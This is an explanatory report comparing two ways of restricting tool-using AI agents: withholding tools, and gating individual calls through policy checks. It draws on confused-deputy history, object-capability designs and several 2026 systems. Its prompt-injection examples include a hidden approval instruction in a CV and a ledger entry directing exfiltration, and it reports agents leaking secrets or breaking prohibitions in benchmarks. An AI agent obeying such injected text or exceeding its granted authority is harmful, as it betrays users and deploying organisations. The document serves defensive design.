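# Withholding Tools or Refusing Calls: Two Ways to Contain Tool-Using AI Agents

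## Tools, authority and the two ways to restrict an agent

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It proposes an action, such as reading a file or sending a message, reads the result, and proposes the next action. It acts through tools, which are ordinary pieces of software with a name and a set of inputs. Computer security offers two broad ways to restrict what an agent does. The people who deploy it can give it no tool for a forbidden action, or they can provide the tool and place a check in front of it that refuses forbidden uses. Designers of shared computers were comparing versions of these approaches by the 1970s, and much of the vocabulary now used for agents, including "capability", "least privilege" and "confused deputy", comes from that tradition.

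### The tool-call loop

A language model outputs text. It can describe the sending of an email, but something else has to send it. That something is the host, the program that runs the agent. In Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, the cycle goes like this:

1. The host sends the model the user's request and a list of tools. Each entry has a name, a description in plain language, and a schema, which states what arguments the tool takes and of what type.
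2. The model replies with ordinary text, or with a structured request that gives a tool's name and the arguments for it.
3. If the model asked for a tool, the host runs the code behind that name: a database query, a web request, a file write.
4. The host appends the output to the conversation and sends the whole of it back to the model.
5. Model and host repeat this until the model stops asking for tools.

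The messages are short. Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting models to tools, and its *Tools* (2026) gives an example in which the list includes a tool named `get_weather` that takes one text input, a location. The model requests `get_weather` with the location "New York" and receives a line of text with the temperature and sky conditions. It receives only the schema and the result, not the code that fetched the weather.

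Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, write the loop as two equations. At step $t$ the model $f$ draws an action $a_t$:

$$a_t \sim f(\cdot \mid p, \mathrm{Tr}_{t-1}, M_t)$$

Here $p$ is the user's prompt, $\mathrm{Tr}_{t-1}$ is the record of earlier actions and the observations that followed them, and $M_t$ is memory that persists between tasks. The action then takes the environment from one state $E$ to the next and yields a new observation:

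$$(E_t, \mathrm{obs}_t) = h(E_{t-1}, a_t)$$

The user's prompt and the text of a stranger's web page both enter through the same $f$, the prompt as $p$ and the web page as an earlier observation in the record. The agent changes the world only through $h$, when a program carries out its action.

According to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, the host returns an error message in the same kind of block as a normal result, with a flag to mark it as an error. If a request is invalid, Claude will retry it two or three times before apologizing to the user. MCP distinguishes errors in execution from errors in the request, such as a call to an unknown tool. Hosts should pass execution errors to the model so that it can correct itself, but they may choose whether to pass on request errors.

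Anthropic runs some tools, such as web search and code execution, on its own servers, and the developer's program usually receives a record of a call only after it has finished. A developer can leave such a tool off the list, but a check in the developer's own code would usually run too late to stop a call.

### Omission and denial

Someone can restrict the agent at two points in the loop. The first is the list of tools that the host sends, together with the credentials behind it. The second is between the model's request and its execution. For example, an agent that sorts a company mailbox may read mail but must not send any.

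Omission restricts an agent by leaving tools off the list that the host offers the model. For example, a host might offer tools for searching and reading mail but none for sending it, and sign in to the mail server with a read-only credential. If the model calls a sending tool anyway, there is no code under that name, and an MCP server returns the error "Unknown tool". The credential matters as much as the list, because an agent without a sending tool could still send mail if it had a command line on a machine where the full mail password is stored in a file.

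Working products restrict both the tool list and the credential. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026), an audit of three agent toolkits, found that the toolkit from the payments company Stripe has a fixed list of permitted actions and, beneath it, an API key with a restricted scope. MCP also lets a server return "only the tools the caller's granted scopes permit", but the server must not change the list as a side effect of earlier requests on the same connection.

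Denial restricts an agent by refusing individual calls. The host lists the sending tool and holds a credential that can send, but a policy gate, which is code outside the model, allows or refuses each call before it reaches the tool. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) defines a gate as a function that takes the tool's name, the arguments and the current state of the database, and returns either allow or reject. When the gate rejects a call, the tool does not run, and the model receives a structured rejection message instead of a result. The model may then make another plan. A person can also allow or refuse calls, and the Model Context Protocol recommends always having someone who can refuse them.

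Omitting the sending tool and denying calls to it both enforce a flat ban on sending. Under denial, however, the host can still send messages, so a bug in the gate can let one out. Omission removes that risk, provided the credential is read-only. Under denial, the model also has a sending tool on its list and gets a refusal when it calls the tool, whereas under omission it may get no indication that sending is banned.

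A gate can check a call's arguments, which a bare tool list cannot do. It can easily enforce a rule such as "reply to colleagues, never to outsiders", whereas omission needs a narrower tool that reaches only colleagues. Mellafe Zuvic distinguishes the static list, which determines which tools exist, from dynamic authorization, which determines whether a particular call with particular values may go ahead. A schema is no substitute for authorization, because it can reject a malformed account number but not a well-formed one that belongs to a thief.

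Both methods act on tools, but the company's rule is about an effect, mail leaving the company. If the agent also has a calendar tool that emails an invitation to everyone on a guest list, neither withholding the send tool nor gating it will fully enforce the rule.

### Ambient authority

Programs usually access a file by naming it. For example, a text editor asks the operating system to open `report.txt`. The name itself grants no permission, so the operating system checks which user is running the editor and opens the file if that user may read it. Security researchers call this ambient authority, meaning power that a program can use just by naming a resource, because its identity or environment already gives it permission. The editor can therefore open every file its user can, even though it needs only one.

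The alternative is a handle, an unforgeable reference that names a resource and carries the right to use it. Ordinary operating systems have something similar. When a program opens a file, the system gives it a file descriptor, a small number that points to an entry in a table the program cannot edit. A second program that receives only that descriptor and cannot open files by name can use only that file.

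Agents tend to accumulate ambient authority. *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a blog post from the security company Semgrep, gives the example of a host connected to a file system, a database, an email account and a command line. The agent has the combined authority of all four on every task, so text that arrives by email can lead it to run a command on the machine. Semgrep was promoting its own protocol proposal, but the point holds for any host that puts every connected tool on one list without further checks.

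### Hardy's compiler

The standard illustration of what goes wrong is a story about a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a machine can run. Hardy published the story in *The Confused Deputy* in 1988 and set it about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. He called it "nearly true" because he had changed some inessential details.

Tymshare kept its FORTRAN compiler in a directory named SYSX. Customers who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The staff had also altered the compiler to collect statistics on which language features people used and write them to (SYSX)STAT. To allow this, they gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in SYSX. The directory also held the company's billing records, in (SYSX)BILL. One customer learned that name and supplied it as the destination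 for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had a license for SYSX, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy considers the obvious repairs and finds problems with each. The compiler could refuse to write into other people's directories, but customers had good reasons to send output there. It could refuse to write into SYSX, but the directory did not have that name when the programmers wrote the code, and some people were entitled to put output in it. It could refuse to write to (SYSX)BILL, but then someone would have to revise the compiler each time a new sensitive file appeared. The output code was correct until the staff granted the licence, and to notice that it no longer was, they would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file. The operating system's own rule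 for opening files had grown to fourteen "and"s and "or"s. Loosening a clause opened security holes in previously secure programs, and tightening one broke programs that had worked.

He concluded that the compiler drew authority from two sources. It acted for the customer when it wrote debugging output and for Tymshare when it wrote statistics, but it could not tell the operating system which authority to apply. This explains the name "confused deputy" for a program with its own authority that a less privileged party induces to misuse it. Tymshare tried a patch, a new system call that let a program "switch hats" and declare on whose authority it was requesting a file. Used properly, the call would have prevented the billing accident, but some applications soon needed more than two hats, and the system had other kinds of authority besides access to files.

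Hardy proposed that Tymshare give the compiler a handle to the statistics file, and that the customer give it a handle to the destination for debugging output. The compiler writes each kind of output through its own handle and doesn't need file names. A customer without a handle to the billing file cannot direct output there. Under the old scheme, one mechanism told the compiler which file to use and another decided whether it was allowed to, and the accident happened because the two were separate. A handle both identifies the file and grants permission to use it. Hardy added that, despite fears of overhead, systems built on handles were usually smaller than equivalent ones built on access lists, because handles replaced so much other machinery.

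He was hardly neutral, since he was an architect at Key Logic, whose KeyKOS operating system used handles throughout. Later work has also narrowed the claim. In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk built a formal model and proved that access control and handles are fundamentally different, but handles in their model do not prevent every confused deputy attack. *Full Provenance on the COSS Causal Axis* (2026) goes through their counterexamples, including a value attack, in which the deputy writes to the intended place but the attacker has chosen what it writes. If the mail agent has a handle that reaches only the company's accountant, a stranger may still influence what the accountant reads.

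### Prompt injection and least privilege

An agent that reads strangers' mail while holding its user's authority is in much the same position as the compiler. Prompt injection is text in material an agent reads that the agent treats as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a CV containing a hidden instruction for a recruiter's screening model to approve the candidate. Databases had a similar weakness, which programmers fixed by keeping commands and data apart. A language model has no such separation, because it only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and doubts that anyone will ever fully fix the problem.

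Hardy's compiler did what its programmers intended with the name it received and only used the wrong authority, whereas an injected agent may choose a different action. Handles and gates can limit the effects of an agent's confusion, but they do not reduce the confusion. Delegation increases the exposure, because an agent may create a helper with broader tool access than its own, or keep a live credential after the user has cancelled the task. *DelegateGuard* (2026) adds both cases and treats agents with user-derived authority as confused deputies in Hardy's sense.

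David C advises designers to assume the worst case, in which an attacker has direct access to any tool the model can call. The post also repeats a rule from a public exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under this rule, an agent that reads mail from the public would have only the tools that the public could have. This is a form of omission in which the list of available tools depends on what the agent is reading at the time.

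Some instructions in emails are legitimate, such as a list of errands that a user mails herself for the agent. Siu and colleagues define indirect prompt injection as a case where the agent follows instructions from a source with no authority to give them and the resulting action does not serve the user's task. In direct prompt injection, an authorized user's own input conflicts with instructions that rank above it, such as the operator's system prompt.

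Most of this advice rests on the older principle of least privilege, which holds that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder stated it in 1975 in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, mainly as a way to limit the damage from accidents and errors. The principle alone doesn't settle whether to omit a tool or deny calls to it. A read-only credential satisfies it directly. A policy gate satisfies it for the agent, which can do only what the gate lets through, but the host still holds more power than the task needs. Saltzer and Schroeder also wanted systems to check every access to every object, which a policy gate attempts to do for tool calls.

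### The senses of "capability"

Hardy called the handle a "capability", a word that writers on agents now use in at least four senses. In most writing about AI, it means a model's competence at tasks such as writing code or planning a trip.

In computer security, a capability is a handle that Saltzer and Schroeder define as "an unforgeable ticket", which the system accepts as proof that whoever presents it may use the object it names. Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use the word this way in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, where agents write programs in which certain variables stand for access to particular files or services. But in their introduction they also write about extending an agent's capabilities with reusable skills, where the word means something closer to competence.

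A third group uses "capability" to mean an item on the tool menu. *Agentao* (2026), a runtime for agents, registers each "capability" with a name, a schema and a description. In Mellafe Zuvic, "capability gating" means deciding which tools appear on the menu. The title *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* is true in this sense, because putting a refund tool on the menu doesn't determine who should get a refund. The title would confuse readers who use the word as Hardy does, since for him a capability is the authorization.

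The fourth sense comes from CaMeL, a defence against prompt injection from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, which attaches "capabilities" to data. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) explains that CaMeL labels data by where it came from and can refuse to let sensitive operations, such as sending an email, use that data. In one of the paper's examples, a program looks at a secret account balance before deciding whether to email an outsider, and CaMeL refuses the email because the decision depended on the secret. CaMeL uses these labels to check operations, and they give their holder no power, so its capabilities belong with denial rather than with omission, where Hardy's belong.

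Some designs mix the senses of "capability". In *AGENTCAP* (2026), a policy engine examines each proposed call and, if every check passes, issues a signed, short-lived "capability token" that the call needs to go through. The token is hard to forge, like Hardy's handles, but is issued only after a policy check.

Model Context Protocol (MCP) also uses "capability" for the protocol features that a server declares it supports, and its use of "handle" differs from Hardy's. In MCP a handle is an ordinary string, such as the number of a shopping basket, which the model carries from one call to the next. Under the specification's guidance for servers that authenticate their callers, such a handle is "a name, not a capability", and the server should check the caller's authorization every time the string comes back, which is unnecessary for a handle in Hardy's sense.

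## Withholding the handle: object-capability designs

Withholding a handle works only if the agent can't get it later. The object-capability model lets a program get a handle in only four ways, so a designer who knows which handles exist at the start can work out which ones the program could ever hold. Operating-system researchers devised the early versions in the 1960s, and by 2026 programming-language researchers were applying the model to AI agents.

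### A list of handles for every program

In 1966 Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn of MIT described a supervisor, the core of an operating system, for a computer that ran many users' programs at once. According to *Early Capability Architectures*, a history of their design and its successors, each program has a list of handles called the C-list. Each entry points to an object, such as a segment of memory, and records what the program may do with it, for example read it but not write to it. The program uses a handle by giving its position in the list. If a program asks for entry 40 and its list has only twelve entries, the supervisor has nothing to look up and treats the request as an error.

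A program can start another one in a separate domain, and the new program begins with an empty C-list. The parent can copy its handles into that list, with the same or weaker rights, but cannot pass on anything it lacks. This helps with debugging, because a faulty program can't destroy its author's files. Dennis and Van Horn also described a handle that can only be used to call a particular procedure. The procedure runs with its own C-list, so the caller can use a service without direct access to the objects behind it.

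The host of an AI agent keeps a similar list, its table of tools, along with credentials that the model never needs to see. The model can't gain access to a missing tool by making up its name, because a name is only an index into that table. The resemblance ends when a tool accepts another name as an argument. If the table includes `read_file(path)`, the model can read any file the host can open by naming its path, so its access is ambient again.

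### Four ways to obtain a reference

Miller (2006), in *Robust Composition*, set out the model for programs that consist of objects sending each other messages. An object can send a message only to an object that it has a reference to, and the reference serves as the handle. Suppose a program contains a mailbox and a summarizer. The summarizer can come to hold a reference to the mailbox in four ways:

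1. By initial conditions: it already had the reference when the system started.
2. By parenthood: it created the mailbox, and at that moment no other object has a reference to it.
3. By endowment: an object that already had a reference to the mailbox created the summarizer and built the reference into it.
4. By introduction: an object with references to both sent the summarizer a message that contained the reference to the mailbox.

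Nothing else works, because an object has few ways to change what it holds. Assigning variables lets it move or drop the references it has, but never produces a new one. That leaves creating objects and receiving messages. Write $R_t(b)$ for the set of objects that $b$ has references to at time $t$. If $b$ already exists, it can gain a reference to $c$ only under this condition:

$$c \in R_{t+1}(b) \setminus R_t(b) \;\Rightarrow\; b \text{ created } c \;\text{ or }\; \exists a : \{b, c\} \subseteq R_t(a)$$

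If $a$ creates $b$, then $b$ starts with at most the references $a$ had, $R_{t+1}(b) \subseteq R_t(a)$. Two groups of objects with no references between them, and no third object that can reach both, will therefore remain disconnected whatever their code does. Miller summarizes this as "only connectivity begets connectivity". If a single object connects the two groups, a reviewer needs to study only that object to determine whether they can interact.

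The rules don't cover plain data. An object may have any number it can work out, and Miller's examples are 7 and someone's private key. This matters for agents because most credentials are strings of text. An agent that finds a password in a configuration file gains power without anyone introducing it to anything, so the host has to keep such strings out of the model's reach.

Miller also separates permission, which is holding a reference, from authority, which is the ability to cause effects. A summarizer with no reference to the mailbox still has authority over it if some helper will forward the summarizer's requests. No one can calculate authority exactly in general, because it depends on what every program will do. But an analyst can calculate an upper bound by assuming that unknown objects will do anything their connections allow and relying on the known behavior of a few trusted ones.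 An analyst who uses this bound will reject some harmless designs but won't approve a dangerous one. Miller found it unclear whether Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege means least permission or least authority, and thought the difference enormous. Authority is the relevant measure for a rule about an effect, such as mail leaving the company.

### Attenuation and revocation

A plain reference gives full and permanent access to its object. A programmer who wants to grant less puts another object in between. Miller illustrates this with the "caretaker", a pattern that Redell devised in 1974. The mailbox's owner creates two objects that share a yes-or-no variable. One, the forwarder, passes each message to the mailbox while the variable is "yes" and otherwise raises an error. The other, the switch, changes the variable. The owner gives the summarizer the forwarder but keeps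 the switch, and so can cut off access at any time.

Deriving a weaker handle from a stronger one is called attenuation. The caretaker limits how long access lasts, and a similar forwarder that passes on only read requests turns full access into read-only access. Every forwarder contains a check, so it acts as a small policy gate. But it holds only one reference, and only the people who chose to use it depend on it. Code that the whole platform relies on can expose everything if it has a bug, but a bug in the summarizer's forwarder exposes only one mailbox.

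Some researchers had concluded that capability systems can't revoke access. Miller replied that they had looked only at permissions. The summarizer never had a reference to the mailbox, and it keeps its reference to the forwarder after its access is revoked, so its permissions don't change. Audits that look only at permissions can also go wrong. Karger and Herbert had proposed giving a security officer a list of everyone with permission to access an object, but the summarizer would be missing from that list even while it was reading mail through the forwarder. For agents, an inventory of credentials alone won't show what the tools allow.

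The caretaker can be bypassed if the mailbox ever returns a reference to itself, because the summarizer then has direct access that the switch can't cut. Miller's remedy is a "membrane", which wraps every reference that crosses in either direction in its own forwarder and can disable all the forwarders at once. A membrane lets plain data through unwrapped, because no switch can take back information the recipient already has. An agent that loses access to a mailbox still has in its context the messages it already read.

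### Capsicum

Unix doesn't follow these rules, because a program can open a file by its path without receiving a reference to it. *Capsicum* (Watson, Anderson and colleagues, 2010) describes an extension that lets a program give up this power. The extension has been part of FreeBSD, a Unix operating system, since version 9.

A program first opens the files and connections it will need, using its user's ordinary permissions. It then makes the system call `cap_enter`, after which the kernel denies it access to every global namespace (any set of names that all programs share), including file paths, process numbers and network addresses. The program keeps the file descriptors it already holds and can receive more from other processes. It cannot leave this mode, and any process it starts inherits it. Watson and colleagues reviewed about 3,000 system parameters that programs can normally query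 and left about 30 available.

Ordinary file descriptors grant too much access to serve well as handles. For instance, a program with a read-only descriptor can still change the file's access permissions. Capsicum wraps each descriptor in a mask of about 60 separate rights, and a handle made from another handle can have only rights that the original has. A handle to a directory gives access to everything below it. A program with a handle to `/lib` can open `libc.so.7` there but can't use the handle to move up the directory tree and open the system's password file. Watson and colleagues banned all upward steps in paths because two cooperating sandboxes might otherwise have escaped by rearranging directories during a lookup, though the ban made Capsicum less flexible.

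Existing programs needed little new code to use Capsicum. Sandboxing `tcpdump`, a network tool with a history of security flaws, took around ten lines. The Chromium browser, which uses separate processes to draw web pages, took about 100, compared with 22,000 for one of the other sandboxing mechanisms it used. Sandboxing slowed the compression program `gzip` by a constant 2.4 milliseconds. It was harder to make sure that a process entered the sandbox with nothing extra, such as a forgotten descriptor or a secret still in memory. Capsicum includes a library that closes every descriptor the programmer has not listed and clears the memory before the sandbox starts.

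### A reply function bound to one thread

The same approach works for an agent's tools. Suppose an agent answers customers' mail using a general tool, `send_email(to, body)`. Its host could instead create a new function for each conversation:

```
make_reply(mailbox, thread):
    recipients = the participants in thread now
    return reply(body):
        mailbox.send(recipients, thread, body)
```

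In Miller's terms, the host holds the mailbox by initial conditions. It creates `reply`, endows it with the mailbox and the thread, and introduces the agent to `reply`. The agent never receives the mailbox, and the model's schema has a single field, `body`. The host can wrap `reply` in a caretaker and use that to revoke the agent's access when the task is over.

| Misuse | `send_email(to, body)` | `reply(body)` |
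|---|---|---|
| Writing to someone outside the thread | Possible | No field for an address |
| Posting in another conversation | Possible | No field for a thread |
| Writing after the task has ended | Possible | Fails once the host switches it off |
| Telling the participants a secret from elsewhere | Possible | Possible |
| Promising a refund that nobody approved | Possible | Possible |
| Sending a hundred messages | Possible | Possible unless the function counts calls |

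The agent now cannot express a request to mail the customer list to a stranger who isn't already a recipient, even if an injected instruction completely fools the model. But if the stranger started the thread, they are already a recipient, and the agent can put the customer list in the body. This is the value attack that Rajani and colleagues described. Keeping the customer list out of that session would prevent it, again by omission, but by limiting what the agent can read instead of what it can send.

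If `reply` looked up its recipients from the latest message each time, anyone who could add an address to the thread could let the agent email that address. The host can prevent this by fixing the recipients at the start, but then the agent can't bring in a colleague when a customer reasonably asks for one. `reply` also restricts only its own recipients, so a calendar tool that emails invitations would still let the agent reach outsiders.

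### Agents that write type-checked code

A host that needed a separate tool for every thread and file would soon have a very long list of tools. Programs avoid this problem by passing handles as variables. In *Securing Agents With Tracked Capabilities*, a 2026 conference paper, Odersky and colleagues therefore have the agent write code. Their system, TACIT, is an MCP server that existing agents can connect to without modification.

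The agent writes a short Scala 3 program and submits it as the argument of a tool call. A compiler checks the program and rejects it if it breaks the rules, in which case the agent receives the error messages and can correct the code and try again. If the program passes, the server runs it and the agent receives the output. The program can reach files, the network and other processes only through a library of typed functions.

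The compiler checks code using types, which describe the kind of value each expression produces. In ordinary Scala, a function that takes a string and returns nothing has the type `String => Unit`. An experimental feature called capture checking adds to the type the handles that the function can use. A function that writes to a file `f` has the type `String ->{f} Unit`, where `{f}` is its capture set. A function with an empty capture set is "pure", meaning it can compute a result from its input but can't write to a file or send anything over the network.

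This lets the compiler reject a program that would keep a handle longer than intended. To work with files, the agent's program calls `requestFileSystem` with a directory and a block of code. The library creates a handle to the directory, passes it to the block and invalidates it when the block ends. If the block returned a function that reads a file later, that function's capture set would include the handle. The type of the block's result is not allowed to mention the handle, so the compiler rejects the program before it runs. Redell's caretaker instead stops late use with a check while the program runs.

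The compiler also catches leaks of secret data. When a program reads a file that an administrator has marked as classified, it receives the contents in a wrapper, `Classified[String]`. The program can transform the contents only by passing the wrapper a pure function, and the result is also wrapped. If the function writes the secret to a file, its capture set is not empty, so the program does not compile. Printing the wrapper shows the agent only a row of asterisks, while the user sees the real text on a separate channel.

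Odersky and colleagues give the example of an agent that compares confidential contracts. A cloud model writes a program that fetches the contracts, computes the differences, has a second language model summarize them and writes the summary to a file. The cloud model never receives the text of the contracts. The second model does, but the organization trusts it with the text and it has no tools.

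TACIT makes some decisions only when the program runs. The library raises an error if a program asks for a path outside the directory it requested, and it compares commands and network hosts with an allowlist. In the published interface, the agent's own code names the directory or hosts it wants, and the top level of the session already has a general permission for input and output. How narrow the handle is therefore depends on what the library will grant. *LACUNA* (2026), a later design that also uses Scala 3, lets the surrounding program make that choice. A programmer leaves a hole for the agent to fill with code, and the agent can use only the handles in scope at that point.

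Odersky and colleagues used a sample software project with a directory of API keys, a database and confidential documents to test whether TACIT keeps secrets. They paired each of 12 ordinary tasks with 10 prompt injections, and added 11 tasks in which the user asked for secrets outright or posed as someone entitled to them. They ran each trial once with the secrets wrapped and once with them as plain text. A trial counted as secure if no secret appeared in the agent's output.

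With the wrapper, both Claude Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax M2.5 were secure in all 131 trials. Without it, Sonnet leaked secrets in 2 of the 11 malicious tasks and MiniMax in 8. The wrapper made much less difference against the 120 injections, which rarely worked even without it. Sonnet resisted all of them and MiniMax all but three. The evidence that the wrapper helps therefore comes mostly from a small sample of 11 tasks, and the compiler's rule is a stronger reason to trust it. The wrapper did not stop the agents from working. Sonnet completed 99.2% of the ordinary tasks with it and 83.3% without it, though the lower figure may reflect time limits and Sonnet's habit of stopping to warn the user about an injection.

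They also moved the four domains of AgentDojo, a public benchmark for prompt injection, to TACIT. Across 963 injection trials for each of two models, the attacker's goal was recorded as achieved once, when an agent booked the right hotel but quoted a review that recommended another. In the office domain, the agent kept a general `sendEmail` function that, unlike a bound `reply`, accepts any recipient. TACIT instead restricted which text the agent could send by returning all mail in the `Classified` wrapper, so the agent could not copy a message's text into the plain-text body of a new one.

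That protection may have prevented some legitimate work. With it, o4-mini-high completed 52.9% of the office tasks, compared with 81.4% under CaMeL, the defence that labels data by its origin. Odersky and colleagues call the two systems' results comparable, but that description fits some of the other domains better.

Writing typed code did not in itself make agents perform worse. On τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline and a shop, three models scored between 0.8 and 3.7 percentage points higher with Scala than with ordinary tool calls. Between 0.3% and 8% of their programs needed another attempt. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software problems, MiniMax solved 41.7% with TACIT and 43.3% without, a difference of five problems. The τ²-bench results don't measure how withholding power affects performance, because the Scala functions there copied the original tools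 one for one, and `cancelReservation`, for example, still accepted any reservation number.

### Cloudflare's Agent Access Model

The Scala designs limit a program while it runs, but someone still has to decide which handles each task should get. In *The Agent Access Model*, a 2026 proposal from the network company Cloudflare, Silverlock argues that organizations should focus their effort on that decision. Silverlock would rather reduce what the agent can do, so that "there is less to judge", while much current work tries to make each access decision smarter. Google's Beyond Zero, for example, has a reasoning engine behind every authorization.

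The limits come from a template that someone writes once for each kind of task. When a task starts, the system intersects the template $T$ with the authority of the person who started it, $P$, and that of the agent service, $S$, and then applies any further rules set by the owners of the data. The result is a ceiling on what the agent can do:

$$C_0 \subseteq T \cap P \cap S$$

The ceiling can never rise while the task runs, so $C_{n+1} \subseteq C_n$. Silverlock calls the mechanism that lowers it the Trust Ratchet. A policy specifies in advance which events, such as reading protected data, remove which powers. An agent can regain a removed power only if someone authorizes a new task.

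Silverlock's example is an agent that checks a company's accounts each night. It is allowed to fetch a report from a payment processor, read two ledgers, open a support case with a vendor and post a summary to the finance team, all within ten minutes. The processor's report is protected data, so when it arrives, the host removes the agent's access to the processor and to vendor support, and withholds the report from the model until every enforcement point has confirmed the change. Later the agent reads a ledger entry with a hidden instruction to attach the account history to a support case, and it tries to comply. The host rejects the call, and the network would independently block a direct connection to vendor support.

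The tool for posting the summary is more restricted than the bound `reply`. Its only argument is an identifier for a result that trusted code has checked and stored. The result consists of a status and some totals, with no free text, and the destination is fixed, so the agent can't write a secret into the message even if it has read one. The method suits nightly accounts but not an agent that answers customers, because that agent has to write prose.

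Silverlock's design both withholds tools and refuses calls. The agent has no general messaging or web tool, but the host still checks every action, and it stops the support case by refusing a call that the agent was able to attempt. Giving the agent fewer possible actions makes those checks simpler, since the host compares each request with a short list and doesn't have to guess anyone's intent. Silverlock reports no tests of the architecture, and Cloudflare sells the sort of network platform on which a customer might build it. Silverlock also leaves open how an agent should serve a team whose members have different permissions. The agent could reveal one member's data to another, but limiting it to what everyone may see would make it much less useful.

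### What the model assumes

Miller's rules describe what happens inside a system that enforces them, and the enforcement rests on three assumptions.

References must be unforgeable. C++ doesn't meet this requirement, because a program can turn an arbitrary number into a pointer and reach an object that nobody gave it. TACIT compiles the agent's code in a "safe mode" that forbids unchecked type conversions and reflection, a feature that lets a program inspect and manipulate its own internals. Text tokens need extra protection because anyone who reads one can copy it. Silverlock therefore ties each credential to a key that only the host holds, so a stolen token is useless without that key.

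An object-capability design must leave no ambient authority. Miller uses the term "magic name" for a name in a program that the system connects to a power the program's creator never supplied. Java has such names because some built-in classes provide authority and a programmer cannot withhold them from code she loads. Magic names can be hard to spot. Capsicum's designers found one in a system call that runs a program from a file descriptor. The call seemed to need no path, but the program's file contains the path of a helper program, which the kernel would then open. Even Dennis and Van Horn's design had an instruction that fetched a handle to another user's root directory, though the handle showed only the entries that user had marked as free. In an agent system, the usual source of ambient authority is a command line, which can restore many of the effects that a short tool list was meant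 to withhold. Odersky and colleagues acknowledge that external commands escape their type checker, and they advise allowing only specific safe commands and running them in a sandbox.

The runtime must also be correct. Capsicum depends on the kernel, and its designers put the rights check in the one function that turns a descriptor number into a usable file, so that no system call could bypass it. TACIT depends on the Scala compiler, the trusted local model, its own library of about 1,000 lines, and the system that runs the compiled code. Researchers have machine-checked proofs that the underlying type system is sound, but not yet a proof that safe mode provides all its claimed guarantees. Library authors can also exempt a module from safe mode by marking it as safe, and the compiler does not verify this. The types do not track some leaks. For example, a program could reveal one bit of a secret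 by running longer when the bit is 1, and TACIT does not try to prevent that.

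## Checking each call: policy-gated designs

In Silverlock's design, an agent with only a few tools still attempted a forbidden call, and the host had to refuse it. Coding agents depend much more on refusals because they usually get a command line, which lets them do nearly everything their user can do. The people who deploy them therefore write rules about which uses to refuse. Those rules help only if every call passes through the check, and a rule about a tool's name protects less than a rule about the call's effect.

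### Deciding and enforcing

Security engineers divide a policy gate into a decision point and an enforcement point. The decision point decides whether to allow or deny each call, and the enforcement point carries out the decision. The same decision code can run in several places. Mellafe Zuvic lists the application's own code, a separate process on the same machine, and a central gateway.

A gate can check only the calls that reach it, so a gate inside the application's code misses any call that bypasses that code. In *Agent Safety is a Box*, Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, proposes running the agent in an isolated environment that can send network traffic only to a gateway, which offers the tools and applies the policy. If the agent writes its own program to contact a payment service, the program's traffic can't get there directly.

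Brooker wants the check outside the model because people use agents for their ability to work around unexpected obstacles. Restricting how a model thinks makes it less useful without providing the firm guarantee that a fixed rule in the gateway does. If the rule limits each refund to the purchase price and each order to one refund, the company can calculate the most it could lose in refunds without knowing about the latest prompt injections. Amazon sells the gateway that Brooker recommends, but the reasoning applies to any gate of this kind.

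A policy gate must treat errors as refusals, which engineers call failing closed. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, part of the manual for its coding agent Codex, describes how a second model can review risky actions. If Codex cannot parse the reviewer's answer, it treats the action as refused, and if the review times out, the action does not run. Google's *Policy engine* describes the gate in Gemini CLI, a coding agent for the command line. A rule can require the program to ask the user, and if no user is present, the program refuses the call.

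Gemini CLI ignores every policy in the administrator's standard directory if ordinary users can write to that directory. This keeps tampered policies from taking effect, but an administrator who sets the directory's permissions wrongly loses every policy in it, and the agent keeps running under whatever policies remain.

### Four strengths of denial

Suppose a developer wants to keep a coding agent away from `.env`, a file in which programmers often store passwords. The developer can express the ban in four ways, from weakest to strongest:

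| Form of the ban | Example | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | The project's notes ask the agent to leave `.env` alone | The model complies |
| Rule on a tool's name or a command pattern | The gate refuses shell commands that match a listed pattern | The pattern matches every command that would read the file |
| Rule on argument values | The gate refuses the file-reading tool when its path is `.env` | The agent reads files only through tools that state a path |
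| Rule on the effect | The operating system refuses to open `.env` for any program the agent starts | Every route to the file runs under that restriction |

### Instructions in the prompt

An instruction to the model has no enforcement point. For example, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads project instructions from a file called CLAUDE.md. Anthropic tells users that this file influences what the model tries to do but doesn't change what the program allows.

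*CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) gives some idea of how often an agent has a tool it is not supposed to use. The benchmark, built at the software company Salesforce, simulates 555 customer-service and office tasks in areas such as retail, travel and payments. The agent gets written instructions for its area of work, and it passes or fails based on a separate list of required and forbidden calls that it never sees.

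In 136 of the tasks, that list forbids a tool or certain arguments to it. Sixteen systems attempted each of these tasks, making 2,176 runs. In 1,250 of them (57.4%), a restricted tool was on the agent's tool list for at least one turn. These runs did not necessarily involve violations, since the agent may never have called the tool, and some tasks forbid only particular arguments to a tool that the agent needs. In the other 926 runs, the restricted tool never appeared because a router gave the agent only the tools for the current topic. These runs are cases of omission, although the router did not select tools to enforce a ban.

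Violations were less common. Banerjee and colleagues also scored 2,640 runs of the 165 tasks that prohibited at least one action, such as changing protected records. Agents broke at least one prohibition in 232 of those runs (8.8%), counting attempts that a tool refused. The other 91.2% do not show that models followed their instructions, because an agent could also comply by doing nothing or because the router never offered it the relevant tool.

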